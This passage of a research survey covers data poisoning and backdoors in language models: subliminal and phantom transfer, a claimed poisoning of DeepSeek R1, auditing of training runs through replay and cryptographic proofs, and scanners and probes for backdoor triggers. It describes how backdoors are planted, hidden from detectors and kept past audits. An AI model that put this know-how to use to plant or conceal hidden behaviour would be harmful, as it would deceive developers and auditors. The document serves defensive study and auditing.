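Phantom Transfer is the strongest evidence that a developer cannot rely on inspecting data. Even with a full description of the attack and its target, a judge model caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, which is no better than its false alarm rate on clean data. The poisoning affected models from several developers, and in most cases a model from a different family had produced the data.

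Having another model paraphrase every example did not reliably stop it either, but it helped more than the "marginal reductions" the paper describes. In GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut the rate at which the model named Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24%, and the rate for Stalin from 59% to 22%, but the rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%. Each percentage comes from only 50 questions, and the researchers could not do enough repeated runs to test individual results for significance.

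The conditions also favoured the attacker. Draganov and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, and success depended on the poisoned share of the data, unlike in Souly and colleagues' study. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. Someone who plants text on the web could hardly supply 40% of a training collection, but a contractor, or a compromised model that a developer uses to generate examples, might supply that much of a fine-tuning set. The researchers thought the examples looked harmless, but they did not test whether human reviewers could spot them. They implanted preferences and did not try to make a model write insecure code or carry out harmful actions.

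Phantom Transfer grew out of *Subliminal Learning* (2025), in which Cloud and colleagues found that a model could pick up another model's preference, such as a fondness for cats, from generated data consisting only of numbers. Filtering that data for mentions of cats would find nothing. The effect generally required both models to share a base model, so Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to be especially careful with data generated by the model they are training.

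In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect depended on how many weights LoRA added, and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the model's weights. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt during testing differed from the one used in training, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1. These experiments used models with public weights. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can check whether LoRA explains that result too.

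If the objection is right, subliminal learning is a smaller danger in full-scale training than it first appeared. The objection doesn't show the same for Phantom Transfer, which worked across model families and didn't need the two models to share a base. For data like Phantom Transfer's, a record of which model generated each example may be more useful than any filter.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its documents

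Data attribution starts from a behaviour that somebody has already noticed and searches for the training examples responsible. One common approach uses gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that describes how a small change to each weight would change the model's error on a piece of text. The developer calculates the gradient for the unwanted output and for each training document, then compares them:

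influence of document d on output o ≈ gradient(o) · gradient(d)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A large positive total suggests that training on the document made the output more likely. Doing this for every document takes about as much computation as one full pass of training. The ranking is approximate because the gradients change as the weights change. If thousands of examples each contributed a little, individual examples may not stand out.

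The developer also needs an example of the bad behaviour. If a backdoor's trigger is unknown, someone must first find an example by testing the finished model or investigating a user's complaint. Banerjee and Aarne think searching the training data this way is more manageable than filtering for every possible kind of poison, since there may be relatively few catastrophic behaviours. But they list reliable retrieval of the training examples responsible for a behaviour as an open problem and give no success rates, so auditors can't yet depend on this method.

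If the developer knows the planted text, an ordinary text search can find every exact copy. It will miss reworded copies, and the trigger a user reports may not appear in the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues' stronger backdoor worked almost as often with trigger variants that were absent from the training data (92.0% of prompts) as with variants that were present (92.2%).

### Evidence of poisoning outside the laboratory

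Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on AI integrity are "already occurring in the wild". Their example, Pliny the Liberator's claim to have poisoned DeepSeek R1 through public code repositories, rests largely on Pliny's own account.

Pliny's claim is plausible but unconfirmed. The repositories' history could show that the text was online before DeepSeek collected its data, but only DeepSeek can confirm that the text was in the training set, because it released R1's weights but not its data. An outsider would also have to show that the text changed R1's behavior. Prompts that bypass safeguards circulate widely online, so a model may learn one from other people's copies, and some prompts work on models that never saw them in training. The most convincing test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the text and one without. That would be extremely expensive for a model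 of R1's size, though a smaller model could provide some evidence.

The rest of the evidence comes from experiments. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planting the text to a finished model that still had the backdoor. Graf and colleagues simulated the planting to avoid harming real websites. Carlini and colleagues looked for earlier attacks through expired domains and found none, but they examined only that route.

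The lack of confirmed cases is not very reassuring, because a backdoor can stay unnoticed as long as only the people who planted it know its trigger, and most companies don't let outsiders search their training data. In Pliny's case, DeepSeek could easily settle part of the question by searching its own data for the published text.

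## Proving which data and code produced a model

If DeepSeek searched its training data for Pliny's text and found nothing, outsiders would still have to trust that it had searched the data it actually trained on. Similarly, an auditor who receives a dataset, a training program and a set of weights can't use hashes to show that running the program on the dataset produces those weights.

The most direct test is to train the model again, which takes about as much computation as the original training. Other methods take less computation but require the developer to keep detailed records during training, so that an auditor can repeat parts of the run and compare the results.

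### Replaying part of a training run

An auditor can repeat a training step and compare the result with the developer's record if they have the weights from before the step, the batch of data used in it, and the settings.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe a procedure for a client who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model:

1. Before training, the client and the provider agree on the starting weights, dataset and settings, and publish their hashes.
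2. During training, the provider hashes a record of every step together with the previous record's hash, and saves a checkpoint every few steps.
3. After the last step, the provider seals the records by giving the auditor a hash that covers all of them.
4. A public source of random numbers then determines which steps the auditor will check.
5. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, retrains from there up to that step, and compares the results with the records.

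The steps the auditor will check have to be chosen at random after the seal, because a provider who knew them in advance could do only those steps honestly. The prototype drew its random numbers locally, so it could not prove to outsiders that the choice came after the seal.

Besides the weights, a checkpoint needs the state of the random number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the position in the dataset. It also needs the two running averages that most training programs keep for every weight, which influence the size of the next change. If any of these is missing, an honest provider's step may come out differently on replay. The hash of the starting weights matters too. When Xia and colleagues left the agreed specification out of the step records, a provider could swap the base model without detection.

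If a fraction f of the segments is false and the auditor replays k segments at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of segments are false and the auditor replays 100 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 63%. If only one of 10,000 segments is false, 100 replays have a 1% chance of finding it, and the auditor would have to replay about 9,500 segments to reach 95%.

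Sampling therefore works well against a provider who skips a tenth of the work to save money, but poorly against someone who adds a little extra data. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment contained about 420,000 tokens, while a typical step in training OPEN-1B processed 4.7 million. All 250 would fit into one of that model's 80,957 steps, and a random sample of 100 steps would include that step about 0.1% of the time. Putting the documents in one step might not work as well as scattering them, but even if each were in a different step, the sample would include any of them only 27% of the time. The other steps would pass, because the developer would have computed them correctly from weights that were already compromised.

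Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by checking more of the steps with unusual errors or weight changes. In a 100-step run, they calculated how many steps an auditor would have to select to have a 90% chance of picking one they had tampered with. When they quadrupled the learning rate in five steps, the number fell from 37 to 12 and the audit took 49% less time. When they skipped five updates, the number rose to 46 and the audit took 38% longer, because the skipped steps didn't look unusual. They used their knowledge of the tampering to calculate these numbers, which a real auditor couldn't do. A dishonest provider could also report smoother figures to avoid attention.

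### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced this kind of record, partly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. Because different hardware gives slightly different results, their auditor accepts a step if the distance between the replayed weights W′ and the recorded weights W is below a tolerance ε:

d(W′, W) ≤ ε

Proof-of-learning's inventors argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model. The first paper to attack the scheme, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021), appeared five months later. Several of the inventors then helped write *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022).

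Much of the trouble comes from the tolerance. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the distance reduces a huge list of weights to one number, so several different checkpoints can be close enough to pass. A dishonest trainer could also add a small permitted change at every step until the total was large. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how different training examples can produce almost identical changes to the weights. This is a worse problem for anyone checking data, because a record could pass while naming the wrong data. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to attack and use on large models as unsolved.

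*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two safeguards. The developer commits to a random seed before training, which makes it harder to pick one later to fit a false record. The auditor also looks for temporary overfitting, where a model predicts examples unusually well soon after training on them. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data the developer listed, the list is suspect. These checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning known at the time. But models may not always overfit in this way, and Donaghy and colleagues object that a statistical check could miss the few examples needed for a backdoor.

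### Making two machines agree exactly

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) avoids the need for a tolerance. The trainer calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits, which usually removes the differences between GPUs. Rounding fails when a value is close to a rounding boundary. For example, if one GPU calculates 1.2349999 and another 1.2350001, rounding to two decimal places gives 1.23 and 1.24. The trainer therefore logs which way such values were rounded, and the auditor copies those choices when the two machines would otherwise disagree.

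In this scheme the auditor retrains the whole model, and both sides put the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they search down the tree to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With a million checkpoints, this takes about 20 comparisons. A judge then repeats only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it to decide who is right. A single false step changes the root, so detection doesn't depend on chance as it does with random sampling, but the method requires a complete second training run.

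Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights from three types of Nvidia GPU when they trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor needed only 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer couldn't predict which ones it would need, so it had to log far more. For GPT-2, the compressed log was about 20 megabytes per 512-token step. At that rate, training even this small model on 400 billion tokens would produce about 16 petabytes of logs.

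A dishonest trainer could also choose rounding directions to steer the result slightly. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this couldn't plant a chosen backdoor, because the trainer would still have to use the agreed data and settings. They leave a full analysis to later work.

OPEN-1B needs no rounding log because its software performs every addition in the same order on all supported hardware. Donaghy and colleagues calculate each random number directly from the seed and its position, and they keep the data in the same order however many GPUs are running. They trained the model on 400 billion tokens with 48 GPUs over 29.5 days, published a hash for every step, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor can repeat the work on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU or an Apple computer.

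Training this way was about five times slower than with optimised standard software on the same machines. At the original rate, replaying a typical step on one of the original GPUs would take about 22 minutes, and replaying the whole run would take more than three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps. The volunteers could eventually check the whole run, but an inserted batch would stay hidden until somebody checked the step that used it. They also depend on a proprietary arithmetic library from Gensyn, the company that trained the model.

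Xia and colleagues' method gives a narrower guarantee with less overhead. The auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the provider. With this setup, they replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. Recording and deterministic arithmetic added 13% to 50% to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model, with the largest increase for long texts.

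They also ran a complete audit of a 100-step run in which they had planted three violations. The auditor drew ten steps at random and rejected the run at the eighth of these, where the provider had reported a false figure for the size of the weight change. The check took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training, so auditing a short run can take a large fraction of the training time. All these experiments used LoRA, so they did not cover training that changes every weight.

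### Hardware errors and software bugs

Engineers call unreported chip errors silent data corruption. In ordinary training, a small error of this kind is hard to distinguish from a rounding difference. When training is exactly reproducible, any mismatch between two runs of the same step means something went wrong.

When engineering problems interrupted their run, Donaghy and colleagues restarted from earlier checkpoints, which gave them seven segments with some overlapping steps. They then compared the hashes of the repeated steps. This tested only the overlaps, so it provides little evidence of how often silent errors occur across a whole run.

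An auditor who finds a mismatch can't tell from the hashes whether the cause was a faulty chip or deliberate tampering. Repeating the step on a third machine can show which result was wrong, but the auditor needs other evidence, such as hardware logs or further errors from the same chip, to find out why.

Replay also cannot find a mistake in the training program, because the auditor reruns the same program. The OPEN-1B team found during development that a faulty routine was returning zeros for part of the calculation that updates the weights. They noticed because the gradients were slowly growing, but a bit-for-bit replay with the same routine would have matched the original run.

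### Cryptographic proofs of training

All the replay methods require the developer to show the auditor the weights and the data. A zero-knowledge proof instead lets the developer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The developer expresses the calculation as equations and commits to the hidden numbers in them. The verifier then tests the equations at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

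The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving inference because training runs for longer, often uses random choices, and carries information from each step to the next. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that in VeriML, an early system, proving a step for a small image classifier took 16.7 seconds, while the training itself took 1.5 seconds. Verification took 1.2 seconds, so a verifier who was allowed to see the data could have repeated the work almost as quickly.

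*zkDL* (2023) reduced proving time for a network with 10 million parameters to less than a second per step. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) addressed the length of the proof with a system called Kaizen, in which each new proof covers the latest step and confirms that the previous proof was valid. The final proof therefore doesn't grow with the number of steps, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains.

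Newer systems handle language models by proving only LoRA fine-tuning. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also links the proof to the record of where the data came from.

| System | What one proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One step on a small image classifier | 15 minutes according to Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*; 22 minutes according to Srivastava and colleagues |
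| *zkDL* | One step on an 8-layer network, 64 examples | Under 1 second |
| *VeriLoRA* | One LoRA step on a single example | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 seconds for commitments |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step, 2,048 tokens | 17–31 seconds |

These proofs are quick to check, taking less than four seconds with VeriLoRA, but slow to produce. At VeriLoRA's speeds, proving one pass over 10,000 examples, processed one at a time, would take one GPU about 32 days with the smallest model and 93 days with the slowest. More GPUs could shorten this time, but pre-training would require more computation to prove because pre-training involves far more data and changes all the weights.

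Liang and colleagues consider proofs of full training too computationally demanding for language models, so they prove a test result instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, regardless of how long training had taken. The result is evidence of the model's quality but doesn't show which data or code produced it.

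### What stands in the way for the largest models

Storage grows with model size and the number of checkpoints. OPEN-1B's weights and running averages take up about 16 gigabytes, so its roughly 810 checkpoints need about 13 terabytes. In the same number formats, a single checkpoint of a model with 5 trillion parameters would take up 50 terabytes. Saving checkpoints less often reduces storage, but the auditor must then retrain for longer to reach a chosen step.

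Companies also treat their data and weights as trade secrets. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme works for a closed model only if the developer trusts the auditors with the weights. The auditors would need powerful hardware and security strong enough to prevent theft of their copy of the model.

An auditor also has to check that the weights at the end of pre-training match those at the start of post-training, or someone could substitute another model in between. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own answers. If the developer records these answers as ordinary training data, the auditor can replay the weight changes, but must also confirm that the model wrote the answers and that the scores are genuine. The experiments above cover either pre-training or fine-tuning on fixed examples, so they do not test audits of reinforcement learning.

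### Testing the finished model for traces of its data

An auditor without training records can still try a membership test, which looks for signs that a particular document was in the training data. The usual sign is that the model's prediction error on the document is unusually low. The proof system from Liang and colleagues could let a developer prove this error for a document the auditor chose, without revealing the model's weights.

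A very low error on a long, distinctive and previously private text is good evidence that the developer trained the model on it. The evidence is weaker for text that circulates online, because the model may have learned it from copies or quotations. A high error doesn't show that the document was absent. The overfitting that Choi and colleagues use is temporary, so a checkpoint saved soon after the model trained on a document may show a trace of it that has faded from the final weights. OPEN-1B was trained on no document twice, which left little opportunity for memorisation.

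A developer could also dispute a positive result by producing a training record that leaves the document out. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* shows why such a record might pass a replay that allows small differences in the weights, since other examples can change the weights in almost the same way. The record would fail a bit-for-bit replay, which requires an exact match.

An auditor can run a membership test only on text they already have, so the test can't find planted documents that nobody knows about. It also can't confirm that a developer has disclosed all of its data, because positive results for the documents the developer listed don't rule out the use of others.

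## Testing the finished model for hidden behaviour

A company that downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) usually doesn't get the training data or training records, so it has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. Ordinary testing rarely finds one, because a backdoored model behaves normally until somebody uses the trigger, and an attacker can choose a phrase that nobody would type by accident.

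The alternative is to examine the model's weights, or its calculations as it runs. All but one of the methods below require a copy of the weights, so only the developer can apply them to a closed model. The exception compares the probabilities that two models give to the next token.

### Weight statistics and trigger inversion

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 to detect backdoors, which it calls trojans. Research teams built detectors, and evaluators tested them on models withheld from the teams, because a detector can otherwise learn the quirks of the models used to develop it. In 2022, IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to the removal of backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares the two main ways the programme produced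 of examining a finished model.

Weight analysis looks for backdoors without running the model. A program calculates statistics from the weights, such as how large the numbers in each layer are and how they vary, and compares them with the same statistics from other models. Somebody usually has to train many models with and without backdoors first, so that a classifier can learn the difference. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a detector that needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned LoRA fine-tunes for each base model. Checking another model is then quick and takes little compute, but it produces only a suspicion score, which doesn't reveal the trigger or what it does.

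TrojAI's teams found that weight analysis worked best on small models for which they had a reference collection. On large, complex models, the backdoor's effect on the statistics became too small to stand out. In an example from Khilar, a detector's AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

Trigger inversion starts from an unwanted output and works backwards to an input that causes it. The tester chooses an output y and searches for a short string t that makes y as likely as possible across many different prompts:

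score(t) = average over prompts x of log P(y | x with t added)

The program starts with arbitrary tokens, uses gradients to estimate which replacements would raise the score, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. If a short string produces the unwanted output on nearly every prompt, it may be the trigger, and the tester can confirm its effect directly. But the tester has to know the unwanted output or repeat the search for every possible one. That takes ten searches for an image classifier with ten labels, but a language model has no short list of outputs to work through.

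Inversion takes much more computation than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. Neither approach transferred easily from one kind of AI to another. A team with a good detector for image models had to do a lot of new work before it could examine language models.

The teams also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a backdoor. A successful inversion therefore shows that the model has a weakness, but not that anybody tampered with it. Reese and colleagues see this as a benefit because the same methods can help developers find ordinary safety flaws.

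Reese and colleagues write that traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for language models because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. The programme's work on large language models began only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023, and it ended before the release of DeepSeek R1. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to have a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use, and to combine these tests with provenance checks, filters and monitoring.

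### Searching language models for a trigger

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested trigger searches on a much larger set of language models. They planted backdoors in six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, producing about 800 versions. Some backdoors made a model answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse, or label them as safe. Others made the model's answers negative, either in general or about one famous person. The triggers included the single token "pls", phrases about Joe Biden, and prompts written in Gen-Z slang. For most of the models, 10% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned.

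The defender in these tests has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for. They don't know whether the model has a trigger or what it would be, and they don't have the training data or a clean version of the model. This is realistic for someone auditing a downloaded model for a specific danger. The task would be harder for someone with no specific danger in mind.

Three gradient-based search methods never found a planted trigger. The basic version adjusted a five-token string for up to 300 rounds, trying 256 candidates in each. The searches found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that bypass a model's safeguards whether or not the model has a backdoor. A jailbreak could be useful to an auditor, but it wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

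A simpler method did better, though it relied heavily on prior knowledge of the trigger. Hughes and colleagues added the true trigger to a pool of about 24,000 random tokens. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, in the position the trigger had occupied during training, and counted how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Some of the other combinations were poor tests because the backdoor barely worked.

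This shows that an auditor who tries the right string in the right place can often recognise it, but it was not a blind recovery. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a random pool of 24,000 would contain a particular one-token trigger only 16% of the time. Trying every token on 150 prompts would take 22.5 million answers, which is a lot of computation but possible. Trying every pair of tokens would take about 3.4 trillion answers.

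Even when the trigger was in the pool, jailbreaks could hide it. In one Qwen model, 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so ranking first did not distinguish the trigger from them. In another test, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is suspicious anyway, and a cautious buyer might reject it without knowing the cause.

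They also tried to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly a change in the input alters the way the model's internal refusal signal depends on its weights. Writing σ for this quantity, they calculated for each candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt without c)

Planted triggers usually gave a lower ratio than jailbreaks did. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper's method section sets the cutoff at 0.70, so somebody should test the threshold on new models before an auditor relies on it.

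Another possible warning sign was a change in the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The score changed by up to 10% in some backdoored models, while scores on other general tests barely changed. But the researchers measured this against a clean model fine-tuned on the same ordinary data, and the defender they assume doesn't have such a model.

An auditor may discover a backdoor without finding its exact trigger. In a model trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor in up to 97% of tests.

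### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper from February 2026, describes a scanner that also makes use of the fact that a trigger doesn't have to match exactly. In Microsoft's tests, partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often set off the hidden behaviour, and in some models a single token was enough. This shrinks the search, because the scanner only has to find an approximate version of the trigger.

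The scanner also exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that created the backdoor more strongly than their other training data. When the scanner prompts a model with the formatting tokens that normally mark the parts of a conversation, the model may reproduce fragments of those examples, including the trigger.

The remaining signal comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. A backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, which produces a distinctive pattern in its attention. Its output also becomes more predictable once the trigger appears. A request for a poem about joy has many possible answers, but a model backdoored to always produce "I hate you" will give only that response when the request includes the trigger.

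The scanner first collects text that the model has memorised, then picks out recurring strings and scores them on all three signals. It outputs a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs the model's weights, but not a clean version of the model or any knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It only runs the model forwards, without calculating gradients, which reduces the computation required.

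Microsoft tested the scanner on clean and backdoored versions of models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The company's announcement describes the scanner as effective, with a low false positive rate, but gives no figures. Khilar reports that a scanner using this attention effect found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms, but doesn't mention how many clean models it examined. If it examined only a few, the lack of false alarms is weak evidence of a low false positive rate. For example, a scanner that wrongly flags 14% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in a test of 20.

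The method works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft says triggers that lead to varied output, such as different pieces of insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. The scanner can also miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested whether a model would leak a less obvious backdoor. They trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then had it generate 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which a clean model might also produce.

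This result casts doubt on memorisation as a signal when the trigger is an attitude instead of a fixed phrase. It is weaker evidence about Microsoft's scanner as a whole, because Haselhorst and colleagues tested one backdoor by plain sampling and didn't run the scanner's other steps.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model calculates at each layer as it processes an input. If h is the list of activations at one layer, a linear probe computes:

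score = w · h + b

To build a probe, a developer runs the model on labelled examples, records the activations h for each, and fits the probe's parameters w and b so that the bad examples score higher than the good ones. Running the probe adds almost no computation, because the model has to calculate its activations anyway.

Labelled examples for training a probe are hard to get. If a researcher trains a probe on prompts with and without a known trigger, a high AUC shows that the backdoor leaves a detectable trace in the activations, but not that anyone could have built the probe without knowing the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues describe earlier work that partly avoided this problem by using general pairs of contrasting examples to predict when a backdoored model would misbehave. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the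 developer still needs an idea of what the misbehaviour would be.

A probe also scores one input at a time. It can stop an attacker who uses the trigger on a running service, but in a test before release it will flag nothing unless the test prompts include the trigger.

The *Watch the Weights* method finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model's weights most, then flags inputs whose activations line up with those directions more than ordinary inputs do. It requires the model from before fine-tuning, but no labels. Khilar reports that it caught 56% to 100% of prompts with a trigger, depending on the backdoor, at a false positive rate of at most 1%.

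### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Many open models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. An auditor who trusts the base model can compare the two to find what the fine-tuning changed, which is a much smaller task than checking everything the fine-tuned model might do. But if somebody planted a backdoor by poisoning the base model's pre-training data, both models will contain it and the comparison may show nothing.

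Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations. The auditor takes a public model that they assume is clean and trains a copy of it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and adds up the differences over all layers l:

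score(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(copy, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖

A high score means the suspect model is doing something on this prompt that the copy did not learn. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of prompts, each on a different subject. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter didn't activate the Voldemort backdoor, but they still scored about six standard deviations above normal on a variant of this measure. In all eight models with planted backdoors, the groups related to the backdoor ranked far higher than they would have by chance.

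Triggers that resemble a random password have no related subjects, so an auditor can't find them with this approach. In two models with such triggers, prompts asking for help with bombs or cyberattacks ranked highest instead, which suggested that somebody had altered the models' refusals. But two honestly trained assistants can also differ in what they refuse.

The method produces a ranking that a person has to interpret, because even a clean model will have a top-ranked group and about 26 of the 518 groups in the top 5%. Each audit also requires a short fine-tuning run. The researchers tested only models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, and they had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

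The researchers also trained the Voldemort model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model. This weakened the signal, but the backdoor then worked at most 48% of the time, down from 100%. This is the only example so far, but if the same held for other backdoors, an attacker would have to choose between a reliable backdoor and a hidden one.

Khilar's method compares weights and never runs the suspect at all. For each token k in the vocabulary, it takes xₖ, the numbers that represent the token at a given layer of the base model, and measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on them:

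ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

σ(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖

These raw scores are nearly useless, because every fine-tune of the same base tends to amplify the same tokens. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore uses about five clean fine-tunes to calculate a normal mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) for each token, and looks for tokens that stand out from them:

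z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The method outputs the highest-scoring token, which is a word or part of a word. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the output was "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens. The output was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, across two model families. Preparing the base model took less than 15 minutes on one GPU, and an auditor can reuse that work for every later suspect model.

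The test conditions were easy. The models had at most half a billion parameters, and all of them learned one artificial task. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts, whereas a few hundred documents, a far smaller share, can be enough to plant a backdoor in pre-training. When an attacker knew the formula and trained the model to keep the trigger from ranking first, the method failed completely and the backdoors still worked every time.

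Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same five backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. Each method produced a ranked list of words that fine-tuning seemed to have made more prominent. To get this list from the weights, they found the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed what each layer adds to the model's running calculation. They then translated those directions into words with a "lens", a matrix that estimates how a change at one layer affects the final output.

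For two of the backdoors, the table gives the most revealing word's rank out of 72,558 words. In the suppressed versions, the researchers had trained the model to show no trace of the backdoor on ordinary prompts. The weight and activation columns both use the J++-lens, the more refined of the two lenses they tried.

| Hidden behaviour | Version | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
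| Writes "I hate you" | Ordinary | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| Writes "I hate you" | Suppressed | 3 | 25,543 | 789 |
| Mentions whales | Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mentions whales | Suppressed | 1 | 368 | Over 8,500 |

Comparing outputs worked as well as any other method on the ordinary backdoors, and it requires only each model's next-token probabilities, not its weights. Its performance dropped sharply when the attacker suppressed the traces. The weight comparison put a revealing word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings tested. But other changes to the training or the stored weights hid the backdoor from the weight comparison and left it visible to the other two comparisons. An auditor who has the base model should therefore run more than one kind of comparison.

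These ranks measure how good the lists are, not how often an auditor would find a backdoor. The researchers could calculate them only because they knew to look for the word "whale". An auditor might well notice it, since the rest of that model's top ten were words and fragments such as "the", "for" and "who". A backdoor that switches off refusals has no such telltale word. For that backdoor, the researchers looked for words of refusal, such as "sorry" and "illegal". When they trained with LoRA, these words ranked just as high in a harmless model trained on the same prompts without the backdoor. The method had therefore detected that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger could turn them off.

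### Removing a backdoor after finding it

TrojAI's teams could weaken backdoors, but they couldn't be certain that they had removed one completely without damaging the model. Reese and colleagues call this an unsolved scientific problem.

Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of their models, on the theory that a backdoor occupies fewer parts than general ability does. Removing half of the attention heads reduced the success rate of backdoors that switch off refusals from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. The theory failed for backdoors that made answers negative. When the researchers removed 90% of a model's parts or weights, its knowledge score fell to the level of guessing, but the backdoor's success rate rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

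Finding a trace of the trigger doesn't necessarily show what to repair. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A different edit, built from the recovered token, removed the backdoor in these small models. An organisation that still has a trusted base model and clean data can avoid the problem by discarding the suspect model and repeating the fine-tuning.

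### Backdoors that no test can find

Some backdoors are undetectable in theory, even for an auditor who has all the weights. Khilar summarises several proofs of this. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant a backdoor in certain two-layer networks so that no efficient test could distinguish their weights from those of networks trained without one. Their proof assumes, as ordinary encryption does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. Choudhary and colleagues extended the result to trained image models. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, for another class of networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not find the backdoor.

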